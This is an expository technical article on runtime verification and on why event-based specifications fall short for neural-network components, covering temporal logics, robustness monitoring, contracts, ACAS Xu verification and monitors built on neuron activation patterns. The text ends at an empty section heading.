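# Runtime verification of machine-learning components

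## What runtime verification checks, and what a learned component is

Runtime verification checks a computer system while it runs. An engineer writes a rule in a formal language that every run of the system should obey. A second program, the monitor, reads what the system does and reports whether the current run obeys the rule. Researchers have used the name since a 2001 workshop, though *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) points out that other communities had long studied monitoring under other names. Most of these rules specify which program events may occur and in what order. They suit code that a person wrote step by step, but not a component whose logic is learned from data, such as a neural network that looks for a runway in a camera image.

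*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) compares runtime verification with three older methods. Theorem proving establishes that a program is correct by mathematical proof, mostly done by hand. Model checking automatically searches all executions of a mathematical model of the system, which often has more states than a computer can go through. Testing runs the system on chosen inputs to find bugs. Runtime verification examines only the current execution. It needs no model of the system and works even on a black box, whose code the engineer has never seen. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) notes that the method is incomplete, since a run without a violation doesn't guarantee that the next run will have none. Leaving the monitor in the finished product partly makes up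 for this, because the monitor then checks every later run as well.

### From a rule to a verdict

The specification defines a set of acceptable runs in a formal language. It describes runs in terms of events, which are observations about the system that matter for the rule, such as a function call, a message, or a traffic light turning green. The engineer must choose these events carefully, because a monitor cannot detect a fault that does not affect the events it receives.

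Instrumentation is the extra code or wiring that produces those events. An early example is Java PathExplorer (Havelund and Roşu, 2002), which inserts code into a compiled Java program so that the program sends a stream of events to an observer as it runs.

A trace is the sequence of events a system produces as it runs. A monitor reads a finite trace and returns a verdict, in the simplest case "satisfied" or "violated". It can work online, event by event while the system runs, or offline, from a log. Offline monitoring adds little overhead to the running system, but its verdict comes too late to prevent anything. Online monitoring leaves time to react, but the engineer has to add the code that responds to the verdict, for example by showing an error message, restarting the program or switching to a backup.

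### One rule and two traces

Java programs often go through a collection with an iterator, an object that returns the items one at a time. The method `next()` returns the next item, and `hasNext()` returns true if an item remains. Calling `next()` when no items remain is an error, so a common rule requires the program to call `hasNext()` and get true before each call to `next()`.

Jin, Meredith and colleagues, in *Garbage Collection for Monitoring Parametric Properties*, write this rule as a machine with four states. It starts in the state *unknown*, and each event moves it as follows:

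| Current state | `hasNext()` returns true | `hasNext()` returns false | `next()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | more | none | **error** |
| more | more | – | unknown |
| none | – | none | **error** |

The dashes mark combinations that should not arise, since asking the same question twice in a row brings the same answer.

Take a list with two items. A careful program produces the trace

hasNext = true, next, hasNext = true, next, hasNext = false

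and the monitor moves from *unknown* to *more*, back to *unknown*, to *more*, to *unknown* again and finally to *none*. It never enters *error*. A careless program checks once and then takes two items:

hasNext = true, next, next

Here the monitor moves to *more* at the first event, returns to *unknown* at the second, and enters *error* at the third. It then runs the code the programmer attached to the error state, which in the version by Jin and colleagues prints a warning. The careless program received both items because the list held two, but it still broke the rule. With a one-item list, the same code would have tried to read past the end of the list.

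A real program creates many iterators, and each needs its own copy of the machine, because checking one iterator does not permit the program to use another. Much of the engineering work is managing these copies. The system that Jin and colleagues built discards a copy once that copy can no longer reach a state that matters, for example because the program has disposed of the iterator. Its average overhead on DaCapo, a standard set of Java benchmark programs, was 15%, compared with 33% for the earlier tool JavaMOP.

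### Temporal logic and the undecided verdict

Engineers often write such a rule as a formula and let a tool derive the machine from it. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for the verification of programs in 1977. To the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies" it adds operators for position in the trace. G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, F φ that φ holds at some step now or later, and φ U ψ that φ holds at least until ψ does, with ψ certain to come. Some versions also look backwards, with ● φ for "φ held at the previous step". The iterator rule then takes one line:

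G (next → ● hasNextTrue)

At every step, if the event is a `next()`, the event just before it was a `hasNext()` that returned true. A second formula comes from Leucker and Schallhart:

(¬p) U init

The bad event p must not occur before the program has called its start-up function, init.

Pnueli's logic defines the meaning of these formulas over infinite traces, but a monitor only ever has a finite one, so it needs a third verdict. The verdict is *satisfied* if every possible continuation of the trace so far makes the formula true, *violated* if no continuation does, and *undecided* otherwise. Mascle, Neider and colleagues credit this three-valued scheme to Bauer and colleagues and call it influential. The start-up formula is undecided until p or init occurs. It is violated if p comes first and satisfied if init comes first, in which case the monitor can stop.

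By contrast, the verdict on the iterator rule can only be "violated" or "undecided" while the iterator is in use. It can never be "satisfied", because any trace that has followed the rule so far could continue with a `next()` call that breaks it. This is typical of safety properties, whose violations always show up within a finite trace. They are still worth monitoring, because a monitor can catch each violation when it happens.

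With other properties a monitor can catch nothing. Consider

G (r → F a)

which means that every request r eventually receives an acknowledgement a. Suppose a request has been waiting for an hour. The acknowledgement may still arrive at the next step, so the trace does not prove a violation. Suppose instead that the system has answered every request so far. A new one may arrive that it never answers, so the trace does not prove satisfaction either. The same reasoning applies to every finite trace, and the monitor returns "undecided" for ever. Pnueli and Zaks drew the general line here: a property is monitorable if, after any finite trace, some continuation would still bring a definite verdict.

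Leucker and Schallhart note that request-and-answer properties are common in practice, and they offer a refinement that splits "undecided" into two provisional verdicts. The monitor returns "presumably true" while no request is waiting and "presumably false" while one is. A more drastic remedy is to add a deadline. If the rule requires an acknowledgement within five seconds of a request, the monitor can report a violation once five seconds pass without one.

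### Rules about measured quantities

Rules about quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or distance, need a different language from rules about events that either occur or don't, such as function calls. The standard one is signal temporal logic (STL), which comes from work by Maler and Nickovic in 2004. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), STL goes beyond LTL in that its formulas apply to continuous signals and its operators can carry explicit time limits. For example, the formula G[0,5] (v < 10) means that the speed v stays below 10 for the next five seconds.

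A plain yes or no loses information in such cases, because a top speed of 4 and a top speed of 9.9 both pass. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, therefore compute a margin, the robustness value, written ρ. For the simple condition v < c the margin is c − v. The value of a longer formula follows from the values of its parts:

- ρ(not φ) = −ρ(φ)
- ρ(φ and ψ) = the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
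- ρ(always φ, over a time window) = the minimum of ρ(φ) in the window
- ρ(eventually φ, over a time window) = the maximum of ρ(φ) in the window

Here are six speeds, one per second, with their margins to two limits:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed v | 7.0 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| 10 − v | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 8 − v | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

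The robustness value of the rule G[0,5] (v < 10) is the minimum of the row 10 − v, which is 0.4. The vehicle obeyed the rule, and its speed was always at least 0.4 below the limit. If the speed at second 3 had been 10.5, the robustness value would have been −0.5 and the vehicle would have violated the rule. A second rule, F[3,5] (v < 8), requires the speed to be below 8 at some moment between seconds 3 and 5. Its robustness value is the maximum of 8 − v over those seconds. The values are −1.6, −0.8 and 0.1, so the maximum is 0.1. The robustness value for the two rules together is the smaller of their two values, 0.1.

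The sign of the value gives the verdict, positive for satisfied and negative for violated. A value of exactly 0 is inconclusive, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes, because it does not distinguish "below 10" from "at most 10". Donzé and colleagues prove that if a signal satisfies a rule with value ρ, then any signal that always differs from it by less than ρ also satisfies the rule. So if the value is 0.4 and the speedometer is never wrong by more than 0.3, the true speed also satisfied the rule at all six readings.

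The guarantee is weaker between readings. *RTAMT* (2025) cautions that a discrete-time computation covers only the sampled instants. The vehicle's speed might have reached 10.2 halfway between seconds 3 and 4. Donzé and colleagues join the samples with straight lines to get a value for every moment, but a straight line never rises above its higher end, so this method would also miss a brief peak between samples. The monitor also can't confirm that a rule about the next five seconds is satisfied until they have passed. The RTAMT tool handles this delay by rewriting the formula to refer to the past, so that at second 5 the monitor checks whether the speed stayed below 10 over the previous five seconds.

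### Contracts between modules

A large program usually needs more than one rule. Design by contract, which was first built into the programming language Eiffel, gives each module its own. A contract has a precondition, which the caller must meet, and a postcondition, which the module guarantees in return. It may also include an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout. Tools compile such contracts into checks that run with the program (Meredith, Jin and colleagues, 2011, *An Overview of the MOP Runtime Verification Framework*).

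Suppose that one module sorts a list of names and another looks up a name by repeatedly halving the list. The sorter's contract accepts any list and promises the same names in alphabetical order. The lookup's contract demands a list in alphabetical order and promises the position of the name, or a notice that the name is absent. What the sorter promises is exactly what the lookup demands. An engineer can conclude, without opening either module, that the two in sequence will find a name in any list that contains it. In the notation that goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, {P} A {Q} means that if P holds before module A runs, then Q holds after it, and the inference is:

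from {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}, conclude {P} A; B {R}

If both contracts have been proved, the conclusion covers every run, but if monitors only check them during execution, it covers just the current run. The checks also help locate a fault, since a broken precondition points to the caller and a broken postcondition to the module itself. Temporal rules allow something similar. Sánchez and colleagues describe tools that generate monitors along the hierarchy of a system's components and then compose them with the system. All of this depends on contracts that a program can test. The sorter's contract is easy to test because a few lines of code can check whether a list is in alphabetical order and still holds the same names.

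### The learned component

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour an algorithm has fitted to data. It is very often a neural network. The basic form is the feed-forward network, in which numbers pass through a series of layers without looping back.

Each layer consists of small units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice for this activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with 0. For a whole layer the calculation is

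h = max(0, Wx + b)

where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the list of biases and h the list of results, known as the neurons' activations.

A toy network of this kind can judge, imperfectly, which half of a picture is brighter. Its inputs are the brightness of the left half, x₁, and of the right half, x₂. It has two neurons in the middle and produces two scores:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)
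- h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.1)
- score for "left" = 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂
- score for "right" = −h₁ + 2h₂ + 1

For a picture with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the sum in the first neuron is 0.8, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The sum in the second is −0.3, which ReLU changes to 0. The scores are 1.2 for "left" and 0.2 for "right", so the network outputs "left". An image classifier used in practice does the same kind of arithmetic with thousands of inputs and often millions of weights.

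Nobody picks those weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and a collection of labelled examples, say photographs together with the correct answer for each. The network processes an example, and a loss function turns the gap between its scores and the label into a single number. The training algorithm works out how this loss would change with each weight w, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

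w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is the step size. After many repetitions, the network gives the right answer on most of the training examples. Engineers then test it on labelled examples not used in training.

The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the training examples came, with the frequency of each kind. If all the photographs show roads in daylight, a snowstorm at night lies outside the training distribution. An accuracy of 98% on the further examples is an average over inputs like those in training. It does not identify which inputs fall in the other 2%, and it does not measure accuracy in a snowstorm at night.

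The correct answer for a given input is its ground truth. In the toy example, when x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, the left half is brighter, so the ground truth is "left". But the network scores "left" at 0.25 and "right" at 1.3, so it outputs "right". Labels supply the ground truth during training, but there are normally none once the component is in use, so a monitor has to assess the output without them.

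Such a monitor can raise a false alarm, by rejecting a correct output, or miss an error, by accepting a wrong one. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images and gets 20 of them wrong, and a monitor rejects 15 of the wrong answers and 49 of the 980 right ones. It has missed 5 of the 20 errors, or 25%. The 49 false alarms are 5% of the correct outputs but 77% of the 64 rejections, so whether they look rare or common depends on the denominator. Many monitors compare a computed number with a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs.

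Hand-written rules for ordinary software also raise many false alarms. In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues monitored the tests of 200 open-source Java projects against 182 hand-written rules and 17 that other researchers had extracted automatically from program traces. They reported 95 bugs, of which developers fixed or accepted 76. They also inspected 652 violations of the hand-written rules and found that 82.81% were false alarms, a similar share of alarms to the 77% above. They could tell by reading the code behind each violation. Missed errors are harder to count, because someone must find the right answer for outputs that raised no alarm.

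## Why specifications of control flow fail on learned components

The rule for Java iterators works because a program that breaks it makes a different sequence of calls from one that follows it, whereas a neural network makes the same calls whether its output is right or wrong. This is the first of five steps in an argument that rules about the order of program events cannot establish whether a learned component works. Some steps are weaker than others, and some also apply to hand-written code.

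### Step 1: Right and wrong outputs leave the same trace

The toy network that judges which half of a picture is brighter was right about the picture with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, and wrong about the one with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4. If the instrumentation reports each kind of operation as an event, both runs produce the trace

multiply, add, ReLU, multiply, add, pick the higher score

A monitor that reads only this trace must return the same verdict for both pictures. The same is true for any dense feed-forward network, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, because the network runs the same list of multiplications, additions and activation functions on every input.

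Software testers face the same problem. They measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs, and a low figure shows that they have left some behaviour untried. *DeepXplore* (2017) found that ten randomly picked inputs ran 100% of the code of every network it measured but activated no more than 34% of the neurons in any of them.

There is an exception at the level of machine instructions, where a programmer can write ReLU as an if-statement, so that the processor takes different routes for different images. Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) studied this as a privacy problem in *Privado*. They found that network code mostly runs the same way for every input, but that several common libraries wrote ReLU as a branch. From the resulting traces, they could guess an image's class with 97% accuracy for handwritten digits and 71% for small colour photographs, close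 to the networks' own accuracy of 99% and 79%.

So these traces carry information about which class the network chose. Grover and colleagues fitted their guesses to the network's own output classes, so a 7 that the network misclassifies as a 1 should leave a trace like that of a 1. They also showed that a tool can remove the branches automatically, with an average slowdown of about 17% for their whole system. According to *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025), whether ReLU becomes a branch can depend on the compiler's optimisation setting. A rule about such branches could therefore stop applying if someone recompiled the same network with a different setting.

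### Step 2: On/off units give paths that nobody wrote

An engineer could still decide to count every ReLU neuron as a branch, "on" if its sum is positive and "off" if not, and record the pattern as the path the network took. Here is the toy network on four pictures:

| x₁, x₂ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.3 | on | off | left | left |
| 0.5, 0.4 | on | on | right | left |
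| 0.7, 0.8 | on | on | right | right |
| 0.02, 0.05 | off | off | right | right |

The pictures in the middle two rows take the same path, yet the output is wrong for one and right for the other. With both neurons on, the network outputs "left" exactly when 6.5x₁ − 5.5x₂ is greater than 2.1, but it should do so exactly when x₁ is greater than x₂. The path determines which formula the network applies, but that formula can still give a wrong result.

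The number of paths can also grow exponentially, because n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. A small layer of 64 neurons allows up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer listing a billion patterns per second would need about 585 years to list them all, and someone would still have to decide which ones were acceptable.

The number of paths only partly explains why these specifications fail, because hand-written programs also have exponentially many paths. For example, 20 independent if-statements give about a million. Programmers cope because they wrote each condition for a reason, so they can write rules about single conditions and ignore most combinations. But no programmer chose what each neuron responds to. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) states that engineers cannot enforce the meaning of an individual neuron and can only study it afterwards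 by reverse engineering.

The maximum also overstates how many patterns occur. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that in a network with random starting weights the average number of patterns is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. Their experiments found a similar number during training. For 300 neurons and five inputs, the bound is 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion, compared with a maximum of 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is still far too many to review by hand. If the input is an image with a thousand pixels, the bound exceeds the maximum and no longer helps.

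Attempts to apply branch testing to neural networks have run into two problems. Engineers of safety-critical software use a criterion called MC/DC. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that it requires tests to give every condition both of its values and to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. *Quantitative Projection Coverage* calls full coverage of this kind "trivial" for networks with the smooth activation function tanh, which has no branches, and "intractable" for ReLU networks.

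Coverage adapted to neurons did not track errors either. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports an experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each for one image classifier. It compared each set's coverage with its share of adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make the network err. The two should have risen together if coverage were a sign of finding errors, but their correlation was −0.54. This experiment used only one network and one kind of attack, but the study's main experiments, with five other coverage measures, pointed the same way.

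### Step 3: The monitor would need the answer that the component computes

Suppose the engineer ignores the inside of the network and writes a rule about the car that uses it:

G (pedestrian → F[0,2] braking)

A specification might require a car to brake within two seconds whenever a pedestrian is ahead. The timing is easy to monitor, but the presence of a pedestrian is not. Instrumentation can report events inside the program, such as a call to `next()`, but whether a pedestrian is ahead is a fact about the street, which the car needs a neural network to determine.

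A monitor that treats the network's output as ground truth misses the errors that matter most. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at second 4, but the network outputs "no pedestrian" throughout and the car drives on. The rule's condition, "pedestrian", is false at every step of the trace, so the monitor never reports a violation. If the network instead detects a pedestrian who isn't there, the car brakes unnecessarily and the monitor again reports no violation.

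Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, identify the lack of ground truth at run time as the main difference between monitoring learned perception and ordinary runtime verification. In many systems, the monitor can read the state it needs and use it as the ground truth. An object detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or give an object the wrong class or size, and a monitor can't detect any of these errors directly at run time.

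A program can easily test the sorting module's contract, but no comparable code exists to check whether an image shows a pedestrian. If such code existed, engineers could use it in place of the network. Instead, they have labelled examples, and *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) observes that this labelled data commonly serves as the specification for vision components. The specification is very incomplete because it gives the right output for the images in the collection but not for the next image from the camera.

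This step rules out a direct check of correctness, but weaker checks are still possible. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan list four: comparing the output with another sensor, testing it against domain knowledge such as the laws of motion, comparing it with earlier outputs, and examining how the network reached its decision. The first three also work for hand-written vision software. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues call such measures surrogates, because a monitor of a deep learning system generally cannot characterise violations precisely and instead tracks something that tends to accompany them.

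*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) tries to restore the basic statements by building temporal rules on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a learned model represents an image. In one example, a robot gripper must not drop an object before reaching the deposit box. Embeddings make it possible to write this rule down, but another learned model now determines whether "holding an object" is true, and the paper acknowledges that closeness between embeddings may not match the logical distinction the rule needs.

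### Step 4: Different situations can look the same

A monitor that reads only the camera image, the network's activations or its output cannot always distinguish a correct output from a wrong one. If a parked van completely hides a child, the camera records the same image as it would if nobody were there. The network then computes the same activations and the same output, say "nobody near the road", in both cases. The monitor also returns the same verdict in both, because the image determines everything it reads. If it accepts the output, it misses the error when the child is there, and if it rejects the output, it raises a false alarm when nobody is there.

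Adding randomness doesn't help. A monitor that accepts with probability p errs with probability p when the child is there and 1 − p when she is not, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. Knowing how often each case occurs helps a little. If the street is empty on 990 of the 1,000 occasions that produce this image, a monitor that always rejects makes 990 mistakes, while one that always accepts makes 10, which is the best that any monitor of this image can do.

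This differs from an undecided verdict in temporal logic, which arises because the run has not ended. In the case of the hidden child, the monitor may have everything the camera will ever record of that moment and still lack the information to reach a verdict.

Most monitors first reduce the image to something simpler, such as an on/off pattern or a single score. The argument therefore applies to any two situations with the same pattern or score, even though two real photographs are seldom identical in every pixel. It also applies to hand-written vision software, so this is a limit on sensing in general and is not specific to neural networks.

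More observations can solve this problem. A second camera across the street might see the child, and so might the first camera a second later. Extra observations help only if they differ between the two situations. Two detectors that fail in the same way will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the failure. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) gives a graph-based method that uses a perception system's structure to calculate an upper bound on how many faulty modules a monitor can detect.

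### Step 5: Checks on the parts do not combine

An engineer would need a contract for each layer to reason about a network the way one can reason about the sorting and lookup modules. In the toy network, the first layer would have to guarantee something about h₁ and h₂. Nobody can say what that guarantee would be, because training adjusted the weights only to reduce the loss at the output.

Changes to a network do not have only local effects either. Suppose an engineer wants to correct the toy network's mistake on the picture with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4. Lowering the constant in the score for "right" from 1 to −0.1 corrects it, because the scores become 0.25 for "left" and 0.2 for "right". But the network used to be correct on the very dark picture with x₁ = 0.02 and x₂ = 0.05, which looks nothing like the first. Both neurons are off for this picture, so the score for "left" is 0 and the score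 for "right" has dropped from 1 to −0.1. The network now outputs "left", which is wrong. This error came from changing a single number, and real training changes every weight many times.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, report that methods for verifying networks part by part are largely missing. They also know of no general theory for deciding when an engineer may combine whole components, such as a camera network and a laser-scanner network, that each meet their own specification. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, adds that if a component keeps learning, an analysis would have to cover every version the component could become.

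This step is much stronger for layers than for whole networks. A layer has no purpose of its own, but the network does, so an engineer may be able to write a contract for the network as a whole.

### From behaviour to data

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) argue in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* that traditional verification does not work for learned components because they are built from examples and generally have no specification, their inputs have an immense number of possible values, and abnormal behaviour often appears only in operation. Since a monitor has no clear behavioural specification to check, they conclude that verification must move from behaviour to data. Much of the field has adopted this conclusion.

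Data-based verification starts before deployment, when engineers summarise the data the network has already processed, for example as a probability distribution or as a set of patterns that the data produces inside the network. During operation, the monitor compares each new input with that summary. Wu and colleagues build one summary from inputs that the network classified correctly and another from inputs it got wrong. Their monitor accepts a new input that matches only the first, marks it as uncertain if it matches both, and otherwise rejects it. The "uncertain" verdict is a sensible response to step 4, because it marks inputs for which the monitor cannot distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

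Verdicts also mean something different for learned components. An error report from the iterator monitor proves that the program has broken the rule, whereas a rejection from a data-based monitor means only that the input is unlike those on which the network did well, and the output may still be correct. A data-based monitor can also miss errors. Rueß and Burton point out that a monitor based on distance from the training data assigns no uncertainty to a training image, even one that the network classifies wrongly.

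Wu and colleagues' conclusion is convincing for classifiers, where the main difficulty is the missing specification. But it doesn't follow that every system with a learned component needs a data-based monitor. For example, a speed limit is still a behavioural rule when a network controls the accelerator.

### The claim that runtime verification needs no adaptation

Rueß and Burton write that testing and proof have to change to deal with neural networks but runtime verification does not, which seems to contradict all this. Rueß repeated the claim a month later. They reason that a monitor checks only the concrete execution, whatever is inside the system. A typical property requires the system to perform an action within n seconds of an event.

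This answers steps 1 and 2 well. A monitor that checks the distance to the car in front, as measured by radar, does not need access to the network's internal paths. This approach also answers the part of step 5 about retraining, since the same monitor can check the retrained version. But it does not answer step 3, because the monitor needs a signal when the event happens, and if the event is "a pedestrian appears", the component under test may be the only source of that signal.

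Elsewhere in the same report, Rueß and Burton themselves write that data specifies the behaviour of learned components. They also recommend monitors for unfamiliar inputs and neuron activations, and those monitors are adaptations. Their claim holds for the monitoring algorithm, which can stay the same, but not for the specification that an engineer has to supply.

They also sketch a way to derive that specification from the rest of the system. Let S be the set of safe states of a car and its surroundings. Working backwards through the controller, an engineer computes which outputs of the perception network would lead the controller to keep the car safe. This set is the weakest precondition, written wp(controller)(S), and the requirement on the network is:

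for every x in S, perception(x) is in wp(controller)(S)

The network as a whole now has a contract that fits the controller's, which addresses step 5. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) develops a related idea for sequences of a network's estimates. Step 3 is still a problem at run time, because x is the true state of the world and the monitor can often get that state only through the network. Rueß and Burton describe the approach as a set of initial ideas that still need testing on real systems.

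### Networks with a few meaningful inputs

The best-known counterexample to the claim that networks have no specifications is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance to another aircraft, that aircraft's direction and heading, both speeds, the time until the two are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advice. It outputs one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, describe a version with 45 small networks, one for each combination of fixed values of the last two inputs. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 ReLU neurons. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) reports about 13,000 parameters for such a network and traces its decision boundaries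 to an earlier lookup table.

An engineer can write formal requirements for such a network, for instance that it must not advise a strong turn when the other aircraft is far away and moving slowly. The network receives both the distance and the speed as numbers. Step 3 therefore does not apply to components like ACAS Xu, and the lookup table also provides a reference for the correct output. Step 4 still holds, because if the sensors deliver wrong numbers, the network can meet its requirements and still give bad advice.

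The case also weakens step 2. A program that tries to prove a requirement for a ReLU network has to consider each neuron as either on or off, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) notes that the search quickly grows exponentially as a result. *Reluplex* (2017) reduces the problem by postponing the choice. Its algorithm lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits the neuron into two cases only when repairs keep failing. In the worst case it still tries every combination. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), in many cases it does not need to split at all, and it proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks. So a program can prove a property of a network's input and output without anyone listing or naming the network's paths.

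Neural networks that process camera images have neither advantage. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate that a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different values, a number with more than four million digits. No single pixel has a meaning that an engineer could use in a requirement.

### Contracts for regions of the input space

Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a compromise for networks that nobody can specify completely. They start with inputs with known correct labels and group those that lie close together and share a label. Each group defines a region with a centre and a radius. They then use Reluplex to try to prove that the network gives the same label to every input in the region, including untested ones.

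For ACAS Xu, 2,662,704 generated and labelled inputs yielded 177 regions with proven guarantees. In 125 of them, the network always gives the expected advice. In the other 52, it is proven only never to give certain wrong advice. The weaker guarantee can still be useful. For example, an engineer might tolerate a traffic-light classifier that confuses green with yellow, but not one that confuses red with green.

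One of their contracts has its centre at (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) and a radius of 0.28, both in normalised units. The distance of a new input from the centre is the sum of the absolute differences in the five numbers. For the input (0.25, 0.35, 0.30, 0.30, 0.38), the differences are 0.06, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, which add up to 0.20. This is less than 0.28, so the contract guarantees the output "clear of conflict". For (0.40, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.45), the sum is 0.33, which is greater than the radius, so the contract gives no guarantee.

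Such contracts can be used in a larger proof. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. One contract, for the brakes and the vehicle, is that the car stops within three seconds if the *classifier's output* is red. The other is that images in the classifier's proven regions get the right label. Together they imply that the car stops in time if the *light* is red. This answers step 5 for whole components, since the proof uses a single contract for the network and doesn't involve its layers. It also answers step 3 inside the regions, because each region takes its meaning from labels that people supplied.

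The proof depends on an assumption that Reluplex cannot check. Reluplex can prove that the network gives the same output throughout a region, but not that the same answer is correct throughout it. Păsăreanu and colleagues state as a hypothesis that inputs in a dense group share a true label. In the brightness example, a region around a "left" picture might extend across the line where both halves are equally bright. The network would then be wrong in part of the region, even with a proof that it outputs "left" everywhere in it. The traffic-light system is only an illustration. The regions they proved for ACAS Xu are for a network with five inputs, and retraining it would mean proving them again.

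The contracts guarantee nothing outside the proven regions, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose turning the contracts' conditions into run-time guards. These monitors detect an input outside all of the regions and switch the system to a fail-safe action.

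## An image classifier monitored through its neuron activations

A network that classifies handwritten digits will also classify a picture of a shoe, because its only possible outputs are the ten digits. The activations inside the network may still differ from any that the training images produced, and since 2018 researchers have built monitors that look for such differences. The property they check is that the network's activations for the current image resemble those recorded for training images of the class it has chosen. As a temporal formula, this is

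G (h(x) is in Z_c)

where x is the current image, h(x) the activations of a chosen layer, c the class that the network outputs, and Z_c the set of activations that the monitor accepts for that class. The engineers' main decision is how far to extend Z_c beyond the recorded activations. If it contains only those, nearly every new image raises an alarm. If it is too large, none does.

### On/off patterns

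Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) describe a monitor that records which ReLU neurons are on and which are off in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. After training, they run the training images through the network again and store, for each class, the patterns that correctly classified images produce in one layer near the output. For a new image, the monitor compares the new pattern only with those stored for the class the network predicted. It accepts the output if at least one stored pattern differs from the new one in at most γ positions (a Hamming distance of at most γ). If 001 is the only stored pattern and γ = 1, the monitor accepts 001, 101, 011 and 000 but rejects 111. In a layer of 40 neurons with γ = 2, each stored pattern covers 821 patterns: itself, 40 that differ in one position and 780 that differ in two.

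The monitor stores these sets as binary decision diagrams, compressed graphs that test one neuron at a time, so a lookup takes at most one step per neuron. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most strongly influence the class score.

They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network that got 1.19% of the test images wrong. Converted to counts for the 10,000 test images, their percentages are:

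| Differing positions allowed (γ) | Images rejected | Errors among them | Share of all 119 errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

Raising the tolerance γ increases the proportion of rejections that are genuine errors from about a tenth to almost a third, but the monitor then misses 100 of the 119 errors. Cheng and colleagues emphasise the credibility of the alarms, and recommend raising γ on labelled validation images until a rejection is likely to coincide with an error. That suits an engineer who wants few alarms, but not one who relies on the monitor to catch most errors.

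The second test used German traffic signs. Its monitor covered only the stop sign and watched a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. With γ = 0 the monitor rejected 32.92% of the images. With γ = 3 it rejected only 4.58%, and 54.54% of those were misclassified. These percentages would fit a set of 240 images. If so, only 11 images were rejected at γ = 3 and 6 of them were misclassified, which is too few to say much about other images.

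An alarm proves that no training image of that class produced a pattern within the tolerance. Cheng and colleagues consider this certainty useful for safety certification because it does not depend on a probability estimated from test data. They also suggest counting alarms over time, since frequent unseen patterns may mean that conditions have changed and the network needs an update.

Later versions dropped the decision diagrams. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), the overview by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, describes monitors that store the patterns as plain bit strings and count the differing bits directly. Another variant, in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), uses two bits per neuron to record which of four ranges its value falls in. This retains more information but makes the Hamming distance harder to interpret. With ordinary binary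 numbering, the neighbouring ranges 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in one.

### Boxes around the recorded values

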